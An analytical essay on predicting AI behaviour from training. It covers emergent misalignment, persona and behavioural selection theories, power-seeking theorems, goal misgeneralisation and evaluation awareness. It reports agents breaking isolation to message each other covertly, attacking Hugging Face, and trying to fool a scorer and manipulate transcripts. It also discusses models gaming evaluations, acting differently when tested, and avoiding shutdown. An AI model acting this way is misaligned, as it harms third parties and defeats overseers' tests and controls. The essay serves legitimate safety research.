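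They also used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent. With one seed, nobody can tell how much two identically trained agents would differ by chance, though the many similar pipelines partly make up for this. Adding up feature values suits objects defined by a colour and a shape, but there is no equally obvious list of features for what a language model might value.

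### Emergent misalignment

The closest finding to the maze result in language models was a surprise. In work published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which coding requests were answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 such examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

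The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The model's later behaviour therefore depended on the context in which it learned to write the code, as well as on the code itself. A forecaster who knew only that the training data contained insecure code could not have told the two cases apart.

Researchers had not expected this result, which the persona selection model now explains. In the discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one of its authors wrote that many observers had been sceptical of such explanations and changed their minds substantially when they learned of the result. So the theory drew on the experiment more than it predicted it.

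Later work found the effect harder to produce than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size). Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that further training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that apparent speed disappeared when they controlled for response length.

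*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and it measures eight kinds of behaviour separately. A theory that predicted the overall rate correctly could still be wrong about what a model would do.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting a text often requires modelling its writer or the people in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which builds a training method on this idea, defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. For example,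 a person may express the same values when writing formally at work and casually to friends.

If training rewards response y to input x, one can forecast the effect by asking what sort of character would say y in response to x, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general. Training on flawed code written for a security course should not have this effect, because someone who writes it is just being helpful.

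The same rule applies to another result that Marks and colleagues cite. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states.

A critic discussing *The Persona Selection Model* online objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. The critic argued that secure code is hard to write and that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught. If a model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, the theory's defenders could therefore have said that it had correctly inferred a well-meaning but unskilled programmer. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, since the code often includes them for no apparent reason. The critic answered that ordinary developers make such mistakes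 every day.

The disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a malicious author, and that a malicious author is twice as likely as a careless one to write each flawed example. One example reduces the odds against malice to 500 to 1. Ten independent examples from the same author shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, making malice slightly more likely than not. If careless authors were more likely than malicious ones to write such code, more examples would make malice less likely. With thousands of examples, the critic's appeal to base rates is therefore weaker than it looks, but the forecast still depends on the relative likelihood of malicious and careless authors writing such code, which neither side measured.

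The theory does not predict how often a malicious character would give malicious answers. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 examples at that ratio would make malice practically certain, but Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 6% to 20% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the theory, because a malicious character needn't give a malicious answer to every question.

The author also conceded in that discussion that a model that stayed harmless after training on insecure code would not have been strong evidence against the theory. The most famous result in the theory's favour was therefore a weak test of it. The bird names are a better test, because it is hard to think of a character whose use of archaic names makes them more likely to be modern. The critic granted that in this example it was harder to use the theory to explain both possible outcomes.

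### What the persona selection model rules out

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the training data would count against their theory. They discuss several apparent examples, in which assistants claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, contradicted themselves within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and complied with harmful requests after meaningless strings of characters. They attribute these to limits in the underlying model, which portrays the Assistant badly, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a character who gets it wrong.

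These explanations may well be right, but they make the theory hard to disprove. It would need an independent test of whether a strange answer came from a badly portrayed character or from something other than a character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona accounts for. One worry is that longer reinforcement learning will produce goals that no persona from pre-training had. In the same online discussion, one of them said that power-seeking or gaming of evaluations could come from a persona or from goals of this kind, and that it is hard to tell which.

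The theory makes some testable predictions. For example, if an assistant must keep its developer's instructions secret, training it to claim that it doesn't know them should make it more willing to lie elsewhere, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not. A developer could test this by running both kinds of training and comparing the results.

Another participant in the discussion proposed an experiment similar to the maze experiment. Researchers would train a model on documents about two invented assistants who both like the beach. John also likes football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes basketball and Dutch Golden Age art. The researchers would then train the model to like the beach and see which other tastes it picked up, varying how many documents described each character and which character's documents came first. This would quantify a loose claim about which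 characters are "close" or "common". Brown and Young's programme includes similar plans for language models, but nobody has yet shown directly that its third and fourth assumptions hold for these models.

### Tests since the theory was published

Several studies from 2026 address whether post-training draws on characters the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares two explanations of Betley's result. The first is that the model infers what kind of author it is imitating. The second is that the broad effect is a by-product of optimisation, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. Removing a set of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight updates only reduced them to 26.6%,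 which is hard to reconcile with the by-product explanation.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also claims direct support for the theory. It used probes, small classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations, and found that they detected emotion equally well in pre-trained models and their post-trained versions. This supports the claim that post-training reuses existing representations. It is weaker evidence about characters, since a model could keep its representation of anger without using it to portray a character.

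*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) starts from a more demanding prediction that if the Assistant's ingredients are all present after pre-training, questioning the pre-trained model should reveal much about how the finished one behaves. It tests this on an assistant secretly instructed to convey a trait, such as a love of owls, in all its responses. The result in the title fits the theory, although recognising a trait in text that an assistant has already written is easier than predicting how training will change the assistant.

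Persona effects also follow some pattern across stages of training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. A separate multiplier for each attribute and task predicted answers to 45 new questions better than one multiplier for everything. This improvement was robust for the OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 model families but varied for others. However, the multipliers were fitted to the behaviour of the trained models. Like the maze agents' scores, they show that behaviour is orderly, but not that anyone could have forecast it from the training data.

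### The behavioural selection model

A second theory starts from what training rewards instead of from who might have written the data. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is based on the principle that we should expect an AI system to have motivations whose resulting behaviour causes them to be selected. Suppose wanting to please the user makes a model write code that passes its tests. If training reinforces code that passes, it also reinforces wanting to please the user.

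The principle rules out motivations that reliably make a model do worse in training than some available alternative. An agent that trained successfully on red diamonds should not end up avoiding them. But it might value red, diamonds or both, since each would have earned the same reward in a maze with one object. Similarly, a coding model might want to help the user, want the reward itself, or want to be deployed for reasons of its own. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

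To choose among motivations that training rewards equally, the theory needs an account of which ones a network is likely to learn. In the maze, the saliency matrix provides this, using numbers fitted to other agents. The persona selection model offers something similar for language models by treating characters that are common in the pre-training data as more likely. The two theories are therefore easier to combine than to test against each other. For a model trained on insecure code, the selection principle predicts that it will keep writing such code in similar circumstances, but does not predict whether it will also praise dictators.

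*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* presents its model as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas, and the model's principle alone makes no numerical predictions to check. A later clarification describes the model as quite predictive in the short to medium term but acknowledges that it omits how a system's motivations might change when the system reflects on them. A commenter on the original piece raised the related problem that selection never stops if systems keep learning after deployment, so a forecast has to specify the point in time it covers.

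### Forecasting misalignment from the data

In September 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues published the most systematic test of forecasting from training data in *Alignment Forecasting*. They posed over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of failure. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. In one of these, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the misaligned option is to congratulate them.

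The forecasters had to predict results for the five most capable models, on datasets not used in fitting. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models read a sample of the data and gave a probability. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so their broad knowledge of AI, which presumably includes published work on emergent misalignment, helped them little. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

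Chen and colleagues did much better with a formula that combines four numbers:

- how often the failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure, as rated by a language model that samples the data;
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, as a measure of how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour in general;
- how often the target model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

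This scored 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting 22% would have given a Brier score of about 0.17. The forecasts are therefore useful for ranking datasets by risk but still have considerable error.

The formula relies almost entirely on the general rating, which fits the idea that bad data shifts a model's whole character and not just one habit. This support is limited because the general rating is the highest of the specific ones, so the two are bound to be correlated. Two of the four numbers also depend on a language model's judgement of the data, and nobody has written down the rule behind that judgement. The formula therefore predicts from few variables but is not quite a theory of why the data has its effect.

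For the four assumptions, this benchmark is the best evidence so far that information about training can predict how a language model will misbehave, and that such predictions carry over to new models and new data. It covers fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time but not reinforcement learning, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in a long conversation. Each model was fine-tuned only once, so the benchmark tests the content of training but not its order.

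Chen and colleagues found that the model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning was a poor predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.410. The model's activations at that stage may be more informative. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

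## How detailed a prediction can be

A coarse prediction concerns a broad property of behaviour, such as who wins a game, while a fine prediction specifies each action. Most of the successful predictions described so far were coarse. Brown and Young's method, for example, predicts which object an agent will prefer but not the path it will take through the maze. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that for large AI systems nobody can make much finer predictions than this without running the system.

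### The argument from irreducibility

The argument has four steps:

1. Large neural networks resemble living systems. Ecosystems and brains are computationally irreducible, and powerful AI systems probably will be too.
2. The fastest way to find out in detail what an irreducible system will do is to run it in the exact environment of interest.
3. Detailed reading of a model's internals therefore can't provide, in the time available, reliable forecasts about situations nobody has tested.
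4. Coarse models built on roughly correct first principles can provide such forecasts, but only about a few aspects of behaviour.

The third step relies on the example of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons upward. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project, and the essay counts it as a failure. The fourth step uses examples from biology and social science. A model of voting may correctly predict that turnout rises in a national crisis, but not by how much. Fisher's principle does predict a number, equal shares of male and female offspring in most sexually reproducing species, but it covers only one trait among many. The essay concludes that safety plans should rely on simple measures, such as limiting the actions an AI system can take, and not on interpretability.

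### What irreducibility means

A system is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through all million. Irreducibility limits only how fast the answer can be found, since running the system does give it. Undecidable questions, which no single procedure can settle for every program, are a separate problem.

Cellular automata make the idea exact. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Here are three of them.

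| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 is reducible. A cell stays at 1 only if both neighbours are also 1, so an unbroken run of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. Dividing the length of the run by two therefore predicts when it will disappear, without running the rule: a run of 1,000 lasts 500 steps. Rule 110 looks no more complicated, but given the right starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for predicting it would work for every program.

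Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, investigated whether such systems become predictable for someone who doesn't need to know every cell. They grouped cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with one symbol, and looked for a new rule that does in one step what the old rule does in N. The new rule has to satisfy

C(f_Aᴺᵗ(a)) = f_Bᵗ(C(a)),

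where a is the starting row, f_A is the old rule, f_B is the new one, t is the number of steps of the new rule, and C replaces blocks with symbols. Running the old rule and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 when all three cells are 1, and as 0 otherwise, the blocks follow rule 128. This works because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. A run of thirty 1s will therefore be gone after 15 steps, whatever the surrounding cells are.

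Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules in this way. That does not make all 240 predictable, because a coarse-grained rule can be as complicated as the original. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 they considered proven irreducible, and the simple coarse version they found for it implies only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. They did not know whether rule 146 is irreducible. They failed to coarse-grain the other 16 rules, and could not tell whether this was for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

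### Which steps the replies hit

This result is compatible with the second step of the essay's argument, which concerns detailed prediction, and supports the fourth, but it counts against the third. Israeli and Goldenfeld found their coarse rules by calculating what the original rule does to every possible combination of neighbouring blocks. They therefore needed the fine detail to find the coarse model, whereas the essay treats the two as alternatives.

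A commenter on the essay raised the same objection about AI. Nobody can list the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers used interpretability to find that an unfamiliar network searches through possible moves and puts a high value on winning positions, they could guess before its first game that it would play well. They might also find a computation that checks whether a model is still in a test environment, alter the result, and watch what changes. The commenter called this picture unrealistically optimistic but pointed out that irreducibility does not rule it out.

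AlphaZero shows that some coarse facts are easy to learn from a system's internals, though the internals may not be the easiest place to learn them. Anyone who knows that AlphaZero trained by playing to win, or who has seen its results, can make the same forecast. How these sources compare is part of the wider dispute over the value of interpretability.

Another commenter disputed the first step because it classes human brains as irreducible. If "irreducible" means that no simplified model makes useful predictions, then people are not irreducible, since knowing someone's goals, habits and knowledge allows many useful predictions. The essay's author agreed completely, and replied that the main point had been how hard it is to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. This is a much weaker claim about the speed of a kind of research, and it depends little on whether brains are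 irreducible. A third commenter added that predictability comes in degrees. Coarse models extend to new situations well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and it is hard to know in advance which field the study of neural networks will resemble.

The author's better argument is that even complete knowledge of a system's internals leaves out the environment it will act in. Once birth control let people have sex without reproducing, biologists could learn from behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. They still know little about which genes produce that drive. Predicting the behaviour from the genome beforehand would have required anticipating birth control as well as decoding the genes. But a theorist doesn't know the future environment either, so the argument applies to theory as much as to interpretability. It favours only theories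 whose principles would hold in almost any environment.

### Instrumental convergence as a coarse prediction

The best-known candidate for such a theory is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists these means as preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips will both usually achieve more if nobody switches them off. If the thesis is right, a forecaster can predict something important about an AI system while knowing almost nothing about its goals, training or internals.

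Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function R gives every state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They define the power an agent has in state s as

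POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from s, and E averages over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

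### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues show that power-seeking is common among optimal policies by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown and 100 different rewards, avoiding it would be optimal in 99% of the assignments.

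The theorem generalises this to sets of long-run outcomes, which can include cycling among several states. Suppose swapping some states for others turns a smaller set of outcomes into part of a larger set, and neither set shares states with the agent's remaining worthwhile options. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal. Since shutdown is a single outcome that an agent can't leave, optimal policies tend to avoid it when other lasting outcomes are available. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's score.

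The result assumes that the policies are optimal, that the set of states is finite, and that the agent knows which state it is in. The theorem also concerns average reward over unlimited time, and "most" gives equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that developers try to choose good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes it away from others.

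Later work relaxed the first two assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond finite decision processes and optimal choice, including to any procedure whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. This is a strong condition, since a maze agent rewarded for reaching red diamonds may have learned to value redness. A forecaster can't use the theorem to work out which reward function, if any, describes a trained system's choices.

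### From useful means to likely behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying takes time and usually fails. An agent that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

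Gallow then works out what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds three biases. The agent favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such. The biases are weak in that they only make an option more likely than it would be if the agent chose at random. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

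Gallow's third bias resembles the theorem of Turner and colleagues, who also measure power by the options open to an agent. They disagree largely about what that measure means. A preference for options amounts to avoiding shutdown in an environment where shutdown closes every option and everything else keeps some open, but not in a decision where the agent can either survive with one option or set off a process that leaves it many. To apply the theorem, a forecaster therefore has to know something about the environment, although far less than a detailed prediction would require.

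Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents are likely to pursue those things, and that many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He contends that arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and that the theorems don't establish it. People, for example, have several goals at once, and most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

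Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will have goals crude enough to override everything else. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence of what the model writes about a hypothetical case, but weak evidence of what an agent will do during a task. An incident the following month was a more direct test.

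### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts.

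According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to pass anyway and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts at all, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

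The evidence about motives comes from an AI system's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The classifications are also based on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which may not reflect everything that influenced the agents.

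### What the coarse theory foresaw

Someone who took instrumental convergence seriously could have predicted that agents pursuing a narrow goal would seek access and capabilities far beyond what their task required, as these agents did. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Some wrote about building general abilities that might be useful to the whole group later. The incident is good evidence that at least some current systems pursue useful means at others' expense, which goes further than Thorstad's first claim. It does not contradict Gallow's results, because they concern randomly chosen desires and OpenAI trained these agents.

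The incident is also evidence against assuming that an AI will act with restraint because it understands morality. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. However, the agents had a limited aim, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. Nothing in the report shows agents seeking the permanent control over humanity that Thorstad's third claim describes.

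The behavioural selection model, a rival theory, explains the main motive at least as well. On this model, agents may come to care about satisfying a scorer, and they will then want to know how it works. That prediction is closer to what the agents actually targeted than a general prediction about power. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't use their findings to choose between the two theories.

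### What it missed

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will usually protect their ability to continue. Several of these agents instead volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks or end their runs, because the results would help other agents. One agent with a very large remaining budget at first worried about giving up its chance, but agreed after others pressed it.

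The theory can be reconciled with this. Some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to gain by continuing. Others may have cared about the group's success. But a forecaster who attributes a goal to the volunteers only after seeing the sacrifice has not predicted the sacrifice. Information about training might have helped more, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

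The theory also does not predict how often a behaviour will occur. Of the tens of thousands of agents that ran, only 1,200 communicated. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Whether an agent took part depended heavily on whether it discovered the others, which is a fact about its surroundings that no description of its goals would include.

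In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about before the investigation: the scale of the attack, the amount of illicit messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to manipulate their own transcripts. She knew an attack had taken place and had assumed the agents wanted to steal answers. This was a reasonable coarse prediction from the task, but it failed because she did not know that the agents already had a way to get the answers and held a false belief about the scorer.

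These details also matter for the kind of safety plan that *The limited upside of interpretability* recommends. OpenAI had already isolated the agents to limit what they could do, a measure that needs no detailed forecast of their behaviour. The isolation failed because the agents found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. OpenAI could have predicted from a coarse theory that agents would look for such an opening, but it needed detailed knowledge of the environment to find the opening before the agents did.

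## Why the same behaviour can come from different cognition

The attack on Hugging Face could have come from a wish to steal answers or from a wish to learn how the scorer worked, so Cotra could not tell which explanation was right just from knowing that the attack had happened. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the same observed behaviour fits several accounts of the cognition behind it.

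Underdetermination is a problem for anyone who tests an AI system before releasing it. The argument has four steps:

1. Tests show how a system behaves in the situations they cover.
2. Several combinations of goals and beliefs would produce that behaviour.
3. In some other situations, these combinations would produce different behaviour.
4. So the tests alone don't settle what the system will do in those situations.

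The conclusion follows from the premises, but people can dispute how many of the alternative combinations deserve to be taken seriously and whether evidence other than test results can rule them out.

### Three agents that act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of the second step in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what the person wants. The person's behaviour is a policy π, and what they want is represented by a reward function R, which scores every action in every state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

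For any policy π, one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward function is. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of wants.

A hypothetical robot charges when its battery is low and delivers parcels when its battery is full. Below are three accounts of the robot, with the reward each assigns to each action.

| Account | Charge when low | Deliver when low | Charge when full | Deliver when full | How it chooses |
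|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational agent | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Agent with no goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |

All three charge when low and deliver when full. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not rule out the anti-rational agent, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. A short extra program can run p on R to produce π, so no account can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each account in the table can also be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. For the rational agent, these instructions assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. All three accounts are therefore close to the minimum possible complexity.

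Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions. So for any explanation of someone's behaviour in which they want something and pursue it sensibly, there is another of about equal complexity in which they want the opposite and act to avoid getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify the form and size of every bias. If they are right, choosing the simplest account would mean choosing a wrong one. Their results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single symbol. They assume a language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short.

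The proof does not rule out forecasting. The three robots act alike in every situation, so someone who knew the whole policy could predict the robot perfectly without knowing which of the three it was. The distinction matters if the robot changes. If further training corrected the anti-rational robot's way of choosing but left its rewards alone, it would start delivering parcels on a low battery and charging when full. The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to give people what they want, which was the problem Armstrong and Mindermann set out to study.

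### Same action, opposite wants

Their poker example shows that rational agents with opposite goals can act the same way. Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want Bob's money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and think, given his confidence, that she will probably lose.

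When an observer knows neither an agent's goals nor its beliefs, different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Alice's call alone doesn't show that she wanted the money or that she expected to win, but an observer who already knew one of these could infer the other.

People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how rational they are, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. People developed these assumptions for one another, and it is unclear how far they apply to a neural network.

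### The CoinRun experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the third step of the argument can hold for trained systems. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. They describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstration of it.

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so success in training could not show which of them the agent had learned.

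An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze could have learned to seek either the colour or the shape. When it was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

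Like Armstrong and Mindermann's agent, the CoinRun agent may not have been pursuing any goal. To test whether an agent has a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely its path is for an agent that pursues some goal, averaged over a list of possible goals, with how likely it is for a fixed policy, averaged over a list of policies. They tried this in a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 to one that got lost when its starting point changed.

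This doesn't refute the impossibility proof, because the calculation begins with a list of plausible goals and an assumption about how agents pursue them. Both are normative assumptions, though mild ones for a grid of squares. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in a large environment it is hard to say which goals to list and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

### A model that recognises the test

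An experimenter can expose the CoinRun agent by moving the coin. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is much harder to expose, since it may recognise a new test too. Such a model may have any goal that gives it a reason to pass, and its good behaviour may end when the testing ends.

The strength of the evidence from passed tests depends on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that one model always behaves well, while another behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If the second model recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in 5% of them and has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row, so a clean record over 100 tests is strong evidence for the first model. If it recognises 99% of tests, it has a 61% chance of passing all 100, so the same record is very weak evidence. If it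 recognises every test, no number of passes can distinguish the two models.

Two studies used probes to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights and found that evaluation awareness increased with size, following a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models from four families. At each model's best layer, a probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

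An AUROC of 0.7 is far from the near-perfect recognition that would make tests worthless. But a probe measures only whether the information is present in a form the probe can detect, so a model might recognise tests better or worse than its probe does. The probe might also be detecting something that accompanies tests, such as the style of an exam question. A model can also contain the information without acting on it. The upward trend with size is more worrying because it suggests that tests may become less informative about larger models, although these studies covered only models with public weights.

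A model that recognises a test may still behave badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and attacked anyway. Evaluation awareness therefore complicates forecasting, because a model may behave better or worse in a test than elsewhere, depending on what it believes the test rewards.

### What varied tests and training history can rule out

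Testers can often design a situation in which two accounts predict different actions. For example, the CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. Similarly, a friend could watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards.

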